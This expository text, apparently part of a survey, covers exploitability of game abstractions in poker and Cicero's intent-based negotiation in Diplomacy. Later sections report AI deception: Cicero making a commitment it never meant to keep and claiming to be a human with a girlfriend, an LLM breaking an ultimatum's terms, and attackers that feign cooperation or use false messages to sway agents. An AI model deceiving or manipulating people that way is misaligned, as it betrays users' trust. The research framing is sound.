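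The formula can be derived from the break-even point of a bluff. A bluff of x pots wins one pot if the other player folds and loses x pots if the other player calls, so it breaks even when the other player calls with probability 1/(1 + x). This probability is 5/6 for the bet of 100, 4/5 for a quarter-pot bet, and 1 for a check, since nobody folds to a check. Treating the bet of 100 as a check with probability 1/6 and as a quarter-pot bet with probability 5/6 gives a calling probability of 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 5/6, which is the break-even value.

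Ganzfried and Sandholm found that earlier translation rules were highly exploitable and that theirs was much less so. But even if a rule gets one calling frequency right, the program plays the rest of the hand with the wrong pot size. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* gives the example of a program whose simplified game includes bets of 10,000 and 15,000, and which faces a bet of 12,000. Treating the bet as either size gives the program the wrong ratio between the cost of calling and the pot it could win.

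### Finer groupings that made play worse

In *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) tested the intuition that a longer list gives a safer strategy. They used Leduc hold'em, a toy game with two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player gets one private card, and one shared card appears between two rounds of betting. The game is small enough to solve exactly, so they could solve an abstract version, take the first player's strategy and calculate how much a best response would win against it in the full game.

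In one abstract game, neither player could tell whether their private card was a jack or a queen. The resulting strategy had an exploitability of 272.2 thousandths of a bet per hand in the full game. When both players could tell all three cards apart, exploitability rose to 359.9, even though this second game allows every strategy available in the first.

Bets gave the same result. In a no-limit version with 12 chips per player and 12 bet sizes, Waugh and colleagues varied which sizes each player could use in the game they solved. The table shows the full-game exploitability of the first player's strategy, in thousandths of a chip per hand:

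| Bets on the player's list | Opponent solved with the same list | Opponent solved with all 12 bets |
|---|---|---|
| All in | 238.0 | 5.7 |
| Pot, all in | 373.3 | 2.8 |
| Half pot, pot, all in | 185.4 | 2.8 |
| Pot, double pot, all in | 255.4 | 0.4 |
| Half pot, pot, double pot, all in | 94.0 | 0.4 |

Every strategy in the middle column is part of an equilibrium of its own abstract game, so its exploitability in that game is zero. In the full game, exploitability is between 94 and 373, and adding the pot-sized bet to "all in" makes the strategy much more exploitable. The last column shows that a player whose only bet is "all in" is almost safe if the solver has considered everything the opponent can do. Waugh and colleagues prove that giving the player more options never makes the solution more exploitable when the opponent in the solved game is unrestricted.

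For language agents, this suggests that limiting the agent's own messages to a short list may be much less dangerous than assuming the opponent will choose from one. Unfortunately, no list can cover everything an opponent might say in free text.

Waugh and colleagues explain the effect with a small zero-sum game. Suppose that in the abstract game the player has only move B, the opponent has only reply c, and the player earns 5. If we add move A, which earns 8 against c, the solver switches to A. But A looks better only because the abstract game leaves out the opponent's reply d. In the real game, the opponent can play d and hold A to 0, while B earns at least 5 against every reply.

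An abstract game can also have several equilibria. For one grouping of the cards, the solver returned a strategy with a full-game exploitability of 345.7, while the best equilibrium of the same abstract game had 232.9. Both have an abstract exploitability of zero, so that measure cannot identify the better one. Ganzfried and Sandholm report a related paradox in which a program can improve when its designers add suboptimal actions to the list and leave out optimal ones.

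### Exact results for competition programs

Leduc hold'em is tiny, so it was unclear whether serious poker programs had the same problem. Two-player limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10^17 game states, and an ordinary best-response calculation would take about ten years at three billion states per second. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) reduced this to 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors. Their method goes through the game as seen by an onlooker who can't see the private cards, and evaluates all the private hands together at each point. This avoids looking up the same part of the program's strategy over a thousand times.

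Seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition had measured exploitabilities of 135 to 422 mbb. One mbb is a thousandth of a big blind per hand, and the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb, and a strong professional aims to win at least 50. Match results did not reliably predict exploitability. The top-ranked program, Rockhopper, had an exploitability of 300 mbb, yet it narrowly beat the least exploitable program.

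The Leduc pathologies were uncommon in limit hold'em. For each of four ways of grouping cards, larger abstract games gave less exploitable strategies. But limit hold'em has fixed bet sizes, so these programs grouped only cards, and the result doesn't show how unlisted actions affect exploitability.

Johanson and colleagues also found that falling exploitability in the abstract game can be misleading. As CFR ran, exploitability kept falling in the abstract game, but in the full game it fell quickly at first and then rose slowly and steadily. The extra computation was making the real strategy worse, which they describe as a form of overfitting. They also solved a game with deliberately wrong payoffs, in which the winner of a hand received a 7% bonus. The resulting strategy was slightly less exploitable in the real game (261 mbb) than the solution with correct payoffs (267 mbb).

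### An attacker with unlisted bets

No-limit hold'em is too large for the exact method, so *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduces an approximate attacker called local best response. It has access to the program's strategy, so after each action it can calculate exactly how likely the program is to hold each possible private hand. For each bet it considers, it calculates how often the program would fold and how often the attacker would win otherwise, assuming nobody bets again. It then takes the most profitable action. This is a legal strategy, so its average winnings give a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

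Lisý and Bowling tested four competition programs, including the second- and third-placed entries from 2016. The attacker's best result against each program ranged from about 3,300 to 5,060 mbb, at least four times what the program would lose by folding every hand. Fewer than 24 mbb had separated the top three programs in their matches against each other.

Most of that loss came from grouping cards. The attacker still won 2,600 to 4,040 mbb when limited to folding, calling, betting the pot and going all in, actions that the programs' lists almost always included. Allowing unlisted bets increased its winnings slightly against one program and not at all against another.

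A fifth program isolates the effect of unlisted bets. It distinguishes every hand but models only those four actions. An exact best response restricted to the same four won 90 mbb against it. When the attacker could also use dozens of other bet sizes, it won 2,403 mbb, more than 25 times as much. Random translation reduced the loss only to about 1,980 mbb. An attacker whose only bet sizes were the minimum bet, three multiples of the pot and "all in" still won 1,849 mbb.

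In the terms used for language, the abstract exploitability is 90 mbb. The translation rule gives every unlisted bet a listed label, so the within-label gap is at least about 2,300 mbb, which is a large, measured example of the inequality between the abstract and full games.

The experiments also show that an imperfect attacker can easily miss a weakness. Local best response, restricted to the four listed actions, lost 536 mbb to the fifth program, although a perfect attacker would have won 90. It won only 619 mbb against the 2013 version of Hyperborean, a University of Alberta program, when it could use all its bets from the start. It won 5,062 when it had to wait until the third round to bet, because it no longer made large bets too early. *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic* (2020) trained a different kind of poker agent and also found that an attacker limited to folding and calling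 could exploit the agent when an attacker with more actions did worse. A failed search for a winning message is therefore weak evidence that no such message exists.

### Solving the game again after an unlisted bet

Brown and Sandholm avoid translating bets by using a method they call nested subgame solving. When the opponent makes an unlisted bet, their program adds that exact bet to the game and solves the rest of the hand. It does the same for each later unlisted bet.

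The right reply to a bet depends on what the opponent could have earned by doing something else. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a coin toss that only the first player sees. That player can sell the coin, which is worth $0.50 on heads and −$0.50 on tails, or let the second player guess the side. The first player loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong. The second player should guess heads 25% of the time, which makes the first player's average payoff zero. Swapping the two sale prices changes the right frequency to 75%, even though the payoffs for guessing stay the same.

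Nested solving allows for this by giving the opponent an extra option in the new calculation to leave and collect an estimate of what they could have earned elsewhere. The solver must then find a reply that makes the unlisted bet no more attractive than the alternatives. Because these values are estimates, the method doesn't guarantee an improvement, but the estimates can be good even when the original strategy is poor. In one test, solving an abstract game 0.02% of the full size gave an estimate of 35 mbb for the second player's expected winnings, close to the true value of 37. A best response could still win 112 mbb against the abstract game's strategy for the first player, about 75 more than against perfect play.

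To measure the benefit, Brown and Sandholm used a shortened hold'em with bets of 50%, 75% and 100% of the pot, without grouping cards. They removed the 75% bet from one player's list but not the other's. The restricted player's exploitability was 1,465 mbb with Ganzfried and Sandholm's translation formula and between 119 and 150 mbb with nested solving, depending on the variant. The best variant reduced exploitability by about 92%, though the test involved only one unlisted bet size.

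Their program Libratus used the technique in January 2017, when it beat four leading professionals by an average of 147 mbb per hand over 120,000 hands. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* now calls methods that rely on a fixed abstraction mostly obsolete. But *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic* notes that both Libratus and the similar program DeepStack still consider only some bet sizes when they look ahead. They use the exact size of the bet the opponent has made, but take possible later bets from a list.

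### Choosing what to group

Someone must still decide what goes on the list. Drabent, Kubicek and Lisy (2025) study the related problem of using a small set of strategies to represent everything an opponent might do. They prove that finding the best set is NP-hard in two-player zero-sum games. Intuitive shortcuts, such as taking the strategies that an equilibrium uses or adding strategies one at a time, can give results far from the best.

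*Abstraction Agent* shows how well a language model can use a written description of the rules to choose features for grouping hands. For each feature, such as how easily later cards could beat the hand, the model describes what scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 would mean, then scores the hands in batches. Ordinary code discards features that barely vary or duplicate others, and groups hands with similar scores.

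The test used two late-stage hold'em situations small enough to compute an exact best response. With 100 buckets, the strategies were about 62% less exploitable than those from the standard grouping by expected hand strength, but with 20 buckets they were about 28% more exploitable. These results used GPT-5.5. Two smaller open models did worse than the standard grouping even with 100 buckets. The method also beat a simple ranking in a betting game about rovers that the researchers invented for the test, so it wasn't relying only on known poker advice.

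One comparison is especially relevant to dialogue. The researchers had a language model describe each hand in words, converted the descriptions to numerical vectors and grouped the vectors by similarity, much as Xu and colleagues group Werewolf utterances. With 50 buckets, the text-based grouping gave exploitability of 3.2% and 18.5% of the pot in the two situations, compared with 1.4% and 4.8% for the scored features. A grouping that used exact winning chances and their variability did best, with 0.5% and 2.5%. Similar descriptions were a poor substitute for similar strategic roles, at least for poker hands. The study grouped only private cards, so it didn't test groupings of bets or messages.

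### How far the comparison with language goes

An opponent can exploit a list of intents the same way as a list of bets, by choosing something the agent will misread. But bets, like prices, can be ordered by size, so the translation formula can handle an unlisted bet by mixing the replies to the listed bets just above and below it. A message such as a plea about a sick mother doesn't fall between two listed intents in this way.

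The rules of poker also determine what a bet does. Any player can calculate the new pot and the cost of calling, no matter who bet, and nested solving depends on this. An unlisted message is usually cheap talk, so it affects play only through the listener's beliefs and reactions. A solver could add the message to the game, but the rules wouldn't specify which opponents tend to send such messages or how a language model will respond.

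This difference can favour an agent whose decisions come from a solver. In a two-player zero-sum game, the agent can safely ignore unlisted talk but not an unlisted bet, because a bet puts chips in the pot. The poker figures don't indicate how much a language model that reads the message could lose.

The fifth program's test is easier to apply to language agents because it compared how one fixed strategy did against an opponent limited to the listed actions and against one that could take others. A researcher can do the same with a language agent by sampling its replies. The hard part is deciding what the freer opponent should try. Lisý and Bowling could cover the useful range of bets with 55 fractions of the pot, each 15% larger than the last, but there is no comparable way to choose evenly spaced messages.

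## Cicero: planned moves as the intent behind a message

In some games, players talk mostly about moves, and the rules determine what every move does. Meta's researchers relied on this when they built Cicero, which in 2022 became the first AI agent to play Diplomacy at a human level while negotiating in free text. Earlier Diplomacy programs typically exchanged messages from fixed protocols. Later researchers built a Cicero-like agent for Werewolf. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero's design in enough detail to trace how a plan becomes a message.

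### The rules of Diplomacy

Seven players each control a European power, starting in 1901. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centers. A player with more supply centers than armies and fleets can build new units, and a player with fewer must disband some. A player who gets 18 supply centers wins outright.

On each turn a unit can hold its place, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across the sea. All players reveal their orders at the same time. When units compete for a region, the one with more support usually gets it, and equal support usually leaves them all where they were. A player acting alone therefore makes little progress. But a unit may support another player's unit, so most negotiation is about who will support whom.

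Before the spring and fall turns, players talk privately in pairs, and nothing they promise is binding. Most games end without an outright winner. In Cicero's games, each player then received a share of the score proportional to the square of their number of supply centers. A player with 10 centers facing six players with 4 each would get 100/196, or about 51%. The shares add up to 100%, so the average across the seven players is 14.3%.

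### What Cicero counts as an intent

Cicero's labels describe the moves likely to follow a message on the board, whereas a label like "ask for a lower price" describes what the message does in the conversation. Bakhtin and colleagues define a message's intent as the most likely set of actions that the sender and recipient will take, on the current turn and several later ones, if there is no further dialogue after the recipient gets the message. An action is a complete set of orders, one for each of a player's units. If Italy asks Austria, "Could you support me into BUL in return?", the intent might contain an Italian move from Greece to Bulgaria and an order for the Austrian unit in Serbia to support it.

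Under this definition every message has an intent, even a greeting, because both players will do something next. The set of intents is finite but very large. A unit has 26 legal orders on average, according to *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), which presents an earlier agent for the game without messages. A player with five units therefore has about 12 million possible actions, and two such players have 1.4 × 10^14 combinations per turn. Cicero narrows this to 35 candidate actions per player. Some come from a model given the conversation, and others from a model given only the board and recent orders.

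An intent records the most likely actions but not how likely they are. "I should be able to support you" and "I promise on my honour to support you" can have the same intent even if the second makes support much more likely.

### How the researchers labelled the training messages

Cicero's training data came from 40,408 online games that contained about 12.9 million messages, none of them labelled with intents. The orders that players gave at the end of each turn often don't match a message, because the sender may have been lying or may have changed plans later. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore trained a language model as the encoder. It predicts a player's orders from the board and the conversation, and they used its predictions as labels instead of the actual orders.

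To remove turns in which someone had probably deceived another player, the researchers dropped the 5% of turns with the highest lie scores from the predictor's training data. A turn's lie score was a dialogue model's estimate of how likely a player was to write something like "you lied to me last turn" at the start of the next turn.

To deal with changed plans, Cicero's developers hid from the predictor everything written after the message they were labelling. When predicting the recipient's orders, they also hid the recipient's conversations with everyone except the sender. They then added two invented messages in which each player tells the other, "I've entered those orders." This made the predictor treat the latest proposal as settled.

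The researchers tested the labels against orders they had written by hand for 194 messages. For "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?", the correct order moves the army in Munich to Burgundy. The simplest predictor included the right orders 77% of the time. Starting from a model that had already learned to write Diplomacy messages raised this to 87%, adding the invented agreements raised it to 93%, and removing likely lies raised it to 97%, which leaves about six errors. But the test used messages whose content could be written as orders, so it doesn't measure how well the labels describe an apology or a complaint.

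Because of these steps, a false promise gets much the same label as a sincere one. If Russia promises support and then attacks, the label is still "support", because the message leads its recipient to expect support.

The decoder is a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which the researchers trained to write each human message given the conversation, the board and the label. Two expert players, both authors of the study, rated its messages in 126 situations without knowing which version had written them:

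| Information given to the dialogue model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Intents made messages more consistent with the plan, but about 7% still didn't match it before filtering.

### From a plan to a message

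During a game, Cicero's planner supplies the intent. It predicts what the other players will do and chooses one action for Cicero, which becomes Cicero's half of the intent. Because Cicero plans to play this action, its messages stay consistent with its orders.

The recipient's half of the intent is a request or suggestion. Cicero picks the action that is best for itself from those that are at least a tenth as likely as the most likely action under both of two models. One model is the planner's prediction of what the recipient will do, and the other imitates what people tend to discuss at that point in a conversation. Suppose both models give three Italian actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.04. The third falls below the cut-off of 0.05, so Cicero chooses between the first two and may well ask for the less likely one. A model of human play fills in the orders for later turns.

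Cicero plans again whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays its latest plan. A message can therefore be honest when Cicero sends it and false a few minutes later. *AI Deception* (2023) disputes that Cicero's messages were honest even when sent, and describes a game in which Cicero, playing France, made a commitment it never intended to keep. The design reduces such messages but can't rule them out, because the decoder sometimes writes a message that doesn't match the intent it was given.

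Honest intents also leak information. Bakhtin and colleagues compare this to telling your opponent in rock-paper-scissors that you are about to play rock. If Cicero plans to attack Germany and uses that attack as the intent for a message to Germany, the message may reveal the plan. The seller who writes "I can't go lower" only when that is true has the same problem. Hostile intents are also hard to train on, because people rarely announce an attack to the victim and the decoder therefore had few such messages to learn from.

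### Filtering messages

Cicero discards many of the messages it generates. A group of 16 classifiers checks for nonsense, such as references to impossible moves. These classifiers rejected 53% of messages in league games. Two other filters deal with intents.

The first filter checks whether a message fits the plan. An action predictor estimates the probability of Cicero's planned action with and without the message in the conversation, and Cicero discards the message if adding it lowers that probability by more than 0.005. The filter caught 13 (65%) of the 20 mismatches that experts had found among 1,013 messages from test games. With so few mismatches, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%, and the researchers had chosen the threshold using the same messages. The filter also rejected 24% of the other messages, so about 95% of its rejections were false alarms.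 An expert who reviewed rejected messages from separate games thought that little of value had been lost.

The second filter is meant to prevent leaks and other strategic mistakes. Cicero writes eight candidate messages for the same intent. For each one, it predicts how the recipient would act after reading it and calculates the expected score of its own planned action against that prediction. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at least 0.007, on a scale where the whole game is worth 1, or by a factor of at least 1.1, Cicero drops the bottom three messages and picks at random from the rest. When experts had a preference between an accepted and a rejected message, they chose the accepted one 62% of the time.

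All eight candidates have the same intent, so the filter shows that Cicero's designers expected a message's value to vary within a label. The researchers set the threshold at 0.007, about 5% of an average player's score, so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time. By Cicero's estimates, then, wording made a difference of at least 0.007 in roughly one case in seven. Those estimates depend on Cicero's model of the recipient, so they don't show how much a real player's response would have changed.

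### How incoming messages reach the planner

Cicero uses intents to control the messages it writes, but it doesn't convert the messages it receives into intents. A language model reads the whole conversation as text and predicts every player's orders by imitating human games. The planner starts from this prediction, called the anchor policy, so the exact wording of other players' messages can affect Cicero's plans.

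An agent that only followed the anchor policy would be easy to manipulate. In one example, the imitation model gave a probability of about 94% to England carrying an army to Norway. Russia then wrote, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!", although England had agreed to nothing. The model then gave 85% to England carrying the army to Belgium, as Russia wanted. In human games, such thanks usually follow a real agreement, so the model had learned to treat them as evidence of one. Meta's 2022 announcement of the agent, titled *CICERO*, gives a similar example and calls an agent that only imitates "highly exploitable".

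Cicero's planner corrects the anchor policy with an algorithm called piKL, which Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. It assumes that each player wants a high score but also tends to act as people usually do in that situation. Player i therefore maximizes

$$U_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

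Here u_i is the expected score, τ_i is the anchor policy, and D_KL measures how far the player's strategy π_i is from the anchor. The number λ sets the penalty for departing from the anchor. If Q_i(a) is the expected score from action a against the predicted play of everyone else, the strategy that maximizes this expression is

$$\pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_i(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

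Each player's best action depends on what the others do, so piKL repeats the calculation. In each round it recomputes Q from the current predictions, applies the formula and averages the result with those of earlier rounds. Cicero does this for 256 rounds with each of the other players.

### A warmer promise

In a made-up example, Russia has promised Cicero not to attack. Attacking would earn Russia an expected 0.05 more than keeping the promise. After a plain promise, the anchor policy gives an attack a probability of 0.2, and after a warmer one it gives 0.05. With two possible actions, the formula multiplies the anchor's odds of an attack by exp(0.05/λ). At λ = 0.1 the multiplier is 1.65, so odds of 0.25 become 0.41, which is a probability of 0.29. The other results follow in the same way:

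| λ | Multiplier | Predicted attack after the plain promise | Predicted attack after the warmer promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.65 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 148 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

The wording of the promise strongly affects Cicero's prediction of Russia's move when λ is large, but when λ is small, Cicero predicts an attack in either case because attacking benefits Russia.

Cicero doesn't rely on one value of λ. It uses a variant called DiL-piKL, from the work on an agent without dialogue in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), which treats λ as uncertain. Cicero uses six equally likely values between 0.001 and 0.3, each about three times the one before. If the gain from attacking stays at 0.05, averaging over these values gives a predicted attack probability of 0.68 after the plain promise and 0.54 after the warmer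 one. (Cicero also rescales λ according to how uncertain the position is, which this calculation ignores.)

A difference of that size can change Cicero's move. Suppose that guarding the border lowers Cicero's payoff by 0.03, while an attack on an unguarded border lowers it by 0.05. Guarding is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 60%. Cicero guards the border after the plain promise and leaves it open after the warmer one, so a Russian player who plans to attack anyway should send the warmer message. Both promises have the same intent, because keeping the promise is the most likely action under the anchor policy in both cases. An opponent in the abstract game therefore couldn't choose the warmer promise over the plain one.

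Wording has less influence when Cicero chooses its own action. It picks the action with the highest expected score plus λ log τ, with λ = 0.003. In the Norway example, the false thanks left Belgium with a probability of 85% and Norway with at most 15%. If Norway kept the full 15%, the anchor term would favour Belgium by 0.003 × ln(0.85/0.15), or about 0.005, so Cicero would still go to Norway if that raised its expected score by more than about half a percentage point. Bakhtin and colleagues write that planning eliminates the weakness they found in the imitation model. Their formula supports this when believing a false claim would substantially lower Cicero's expected score, but wording can still affect close decisions and predictions about other players.

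In another example, Cicero, playing France, offers England a truce. If England accepts, Cicero predicts with 85% probability that England's fleet will withdraw, and starts moving its own forces away. If England replies angrily, Cicero predicts an attack with about 90% probability and defends. If England accepts on condition that Cicero also move its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies on the coast, because moving them would leave it too vulnerable.

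In Diplomacy without messages, piKL made agents stronger and kept their play human-like. Jacob and colleagues found that with λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it slightly outscored an unrestricted search and predicted human orders better. Their proof that piKL approaches a Nash equilibrium, with an error that depends on λ, covers only two-player zero-sum games, so it gives no limit on how much an opponent could gain against Cicero in seven-player Diplomacy.

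### A value function that ignores conversation

The expected scores in piKL come from a value function, a neural network that estimates each player's final score from the board and recent orders. Bakhtin and colleagues trained it by having the agent play against itself without messages, because simulating the conversations would have taken an enormous amount of computation. They accounted for talk indirectly, by keeping play close to a model of how all seven human players act together. If allies in human games often coordinate an attack after talking privately, that model reproduces the coordination even though no messages are simulated.

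This indirect method worked fairly well. Against six agents that coordinated their orders, an agent using this value function scored 55%, compared with 47% for one whose value function assumed that players act independently. But the value function gives two positions with the same pieces and recent orders the same value, even if Cicero has just insulted Turkey in one of them. A message can therefore change Cicero's estimate of its own prospects only by changing Cicero's predictions of what players will do this turn.

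The researchers let messages affect value estimates only through predicted actions because friendly messages in human games often accompany good results without causing them. A network that estimated the value of messages directly could easily mistake that correlation for causation. The restriction also lets the planner reject proposals that would be bad for the recipient. The drawback is that Cicero assigns no value to being trusted on later turns.

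### Messages that planned moves don't describe

Bakhtin and colleagues considered intents that would also specify a tone, another player's moves or a few specific orders to discuss. They decided against these because richer intents are harder to label in human messages, harder for a planner to choose, and more likely to require output unlike the decoder's training data. They acknowledge that Cicero doesn't model how its messages affect relationships over a whole game. It also has little control over when to ask a question, reveal information or explain a decision.

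*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) classifies messages more broadly than Cicero's intents do. Its list of tactics includes a category for plans and goals about moves, which is close to what Cicero's intents record. It also includes reassurance, meaning supportive messages about the recipient's position. Cicero's decoder can write reassuring messages because it learned from people who did, but the planner can't specify reassurance as an intent.

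Threats are hard to represent for a different reason. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which tests general-purpose language models on the game, quotes an ultimatum from a model playing France. The model tells Italy to withdraw two armies, offers to redirect a French army if Italy complies, and threatens to send every French army south if it refuses. Italy complied fully, but France still invaded. An intent in Cicero's sense contains one expected course of action, so it would record either compliance or refusal and omit how France's response depends on Italy's choice.

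Some messages have nothing to do with moves. *AI Deception* describes one in which Cicero claimed to be a human with a girlfriend, which may have made the other player trust it more. Cicero's developers had tried to prevent invented personal details by blocking about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "previous game".

*Should I Trust You?* (2025) later examined incoming messages more explicitly by converting requests into formal proposals and using Cicero's value function to estimate whether they are deceptive. This works somewhat like an encoder for incoming text, but it covers only messages that explicitly ask another player for a specific order, so it would not cover the warmer promise from Russia.

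### What the league results measure

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. It sent 5,277 messages and had 82 opponents, who weren't told that one of the players was a program. Its mean score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

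Talking with other players helped Cicero coordinate with them, as measured by how often players supported each other's moves and the supported move took place. This happened 2.6 times per game with the orders Cicero gave, and would have happened 2.1 times with the orders it had planned before the turn's conversation began. The figure for human players in the same games was 3.5.

These results show that Cicero did well against ordinary opponents, but they don't measure how exploitable it was. Players were anonymous within each game and had no reason to look for weaknesses in a program. Nobody trained an opponent to beat Cicero, and the score doesn't separate the effect of its moves from the effect of its messages. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports later games against informed human players.

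Ordinary play, even by experts, can find only a fraction of the gain available against an agent. In Diplomacy without messages, Gray and colleagues had two top human players each compete against six copies of an agent that imitated human moves. The humans averaged a score of 22.5% over 35 games, about 8 points above an equal share. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning against the same agent scored at least 54%, about 40 points above an equal share.

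### The search for an exploitability figure with dialogue

No one appears to have published an exploitability figure for Cicero in games with messages, but researchers have estimated exploitability for several agents that play without messages. Against SearchBot, the main agent of Gray and colleagues, the same two experts averaged only 5.7%. SearchBot was too slow to train an attacker against directly, so the researchers trained one against a faster, weaker imitation of it. This attacker scored at least 42% against SearchBot. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) trained attackers directly against slow search agents, but in a two-player version of the game.

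Such figures can be misleading even in games without messages. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) points out that a group of agents could have low exploitability without being good at the game, if they played fixed moves and united against anyone who deviated.

Training an attacker against Cicero would take much more computing power. In league games, Cicero took 10 to 30 seconds to write a message, used a separate machine for its conversation with each of the other players, and sent about 130 messages per game. Reinforcement learning usually needs a very large number of games, so the computing power needed to train against the complete system would be enormous.

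The closest published evidence comes from simulated games in which Bakhtin and colleagues put one agent against six copies of another. They varied how many messages the single agent sent, using a setting that raised the number about fourfold:

| Single agent | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six copies of Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| Imitation agent, more messages | 23.6% | 4.8% |
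| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero, more messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Cicero, more messages, no intents or filters | 52.0% | not reported |

An imitation agent gained 9.3 points against copies of itself just by writing more often. These agents had learned from human games that frequent friendly messages usually come from friends. A list of planned moves wouldn't reveal this weakness, because an intent doesn't record how many messages a player sends. In Cicero, a separate model and some hand-written rules decide when to write and to whom.

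Six copies of Cicero were much harder to influence. A single Cicero playing against them gained 1.4 points by sending more messages, little more than the reported margin of error of 1.2. This small gain is encouraging, but the extra messages came from Cicero's usual decoder, and the single agent wasn't trained to find effective wording. The result is therefore closer to a measure of abstract exploitability than to a test against a best response in free text.

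The simulations also provided no evidence that intents improve Cicero's score. Without intents and filters, it scored slightly higher against imitation agents, probably because more of its messages were sent, and about the same against copies of Cicero. The main evidence for intents is the expert ratings of message quality.

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) measures how exploitable other language agents are when they exchange messages. It changes the rules of Diplomacy so that players earn points by keeping fewer units than they have supply centers, which rewards disarmament. The researchers tested agents built on GPT-4 and other language models against an attacker that first cooperates as a GPT-4 agent. Once the others have disarmed or three years have passed, the attacker switches to a strategy trained on Diplomacy without messages and captures their supply centers.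 A single attacker could gain at the others' expense, and its victims continued to attribute peaceful motives to it long after it had turned hostile. The attacker profited from the timing of its moves, and the researchers didn't search for more effective messages.

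## Human games against Cicero: what move-based intents did and did not record

For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games against Cicero. Unlike in the league, every participant knew that an AI was playing. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero took the other seats. Across all games, humans filled 69 seats and Cicero filled 99. The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Humans wrote 7,395 of the 27,665 messages.

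Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 59% of the seats, so it would have won about 14 if every seat had an equal chance. Its lead over humans in final supply centers varied by country. Humans playing Austria averaged 1.0 centers, compared with 7.9 for Cicero, but with Italy humans averaged 3.9 and Cicero 4.1.

Nobody asked the participants to look for wording that would beat Cicero, so the games record ordinary play and don't measure its exploitability. The study recorded what players planned, wrote and finally ordered, so it shows how much of a conversation's content remains when researchers reduce it to moves.

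### Turning sentences into moves

To compare messages with orders, the researchers encoded the messages in Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which represents the meaning of a sentence as a graph. The nodes are concepts, such as "move" or "ally", and labelled links show who does what to whom. Sentences with different wording but the same meaning can have the same graph.

In one example, England tells Germany that it could take St Petersburg from Russia if it is in Sweden next turn, and adds, "I will support you there." The last sentence becomes a "support" concept, in which England's fleet in Norway supports a German fleet moving from the Skagerrak to Sweden. The sentence names neither fleet, so the annotator has to work them out from the map.

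Annotators labelled 8,878 utterances from earlier human games. About half (4,412) got an empty graph because they contained no move in the game, such as "Lemme think about your idea". Another 3,306 left something out, such as which unit would move, and 562 were agreements that didn't specify what the player was agreeing to. Only 598 had complete information.

The researchers trained a parser on these examples to label new messages. It scored 66.6 out of 100 on SMATCH, a measure of how closely the parser's graph matches the human one. A general-purpose AMR parser scored 22.8 on the same messages. Training on Diplomacy raised the score to 61.9, and most of the remaining improvement came from giving the parser each message's sender and recipient.

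AMR can express more than Cicero's intents can. Its Diplomacy version has concepts for threats, warnings and betrayal, and can mark conditions, so in principle it could represent an ultimatum. But the study's measures of promises and persuasion use only the moves.

### Broken commitments and persuasion

Before each turn's negotiation, human players entered the orders they were planning to give. For Cicero, the researchers used the planned moves that it passes to its dialogue model. They could then define two events by comparing sets of orders. Let P be a player's orders as planned before talking and F the player's final orders. If player i promises player j an action a, the promise is a broken commitment when

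$$a \notin F_i$$

If player i instead suggests that player j take action a, the suggestion counts as successful persuasion when

$$a \in F_j \quad \text{and} \quad a \notin P_j$$

For example, if Germany agrees to move to Sweden but attacks Norway, it has broken a commitment. If Germany was planning to enter the North Sea but goes to Sweden after England suggests it, England has persuaded Germany.

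Neither definition depends on motives or causes. A player who changes plans to meet a new threat and doesn't tell an ally counts as having broken a commitment, and a player who adopts a suggested move for some unrelated reason counts as having been persuaded. The definition of persuasion also misses some successes, such as talking a neighbour out of an attack without suggesting a specific order to give instead.

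The broken-commitment detector flagged 39 of 4,792 expert-labeled messages. The experts agreed with 20 of these flags, a precision of 0.51. They had identified 28 broken commitments, so the detector's recall, the share of cases it found, was 0.71. With only 39 flagged messages, the true precision could plausibly lie between about 0.36 and 0.66. The persuasion detector had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72.

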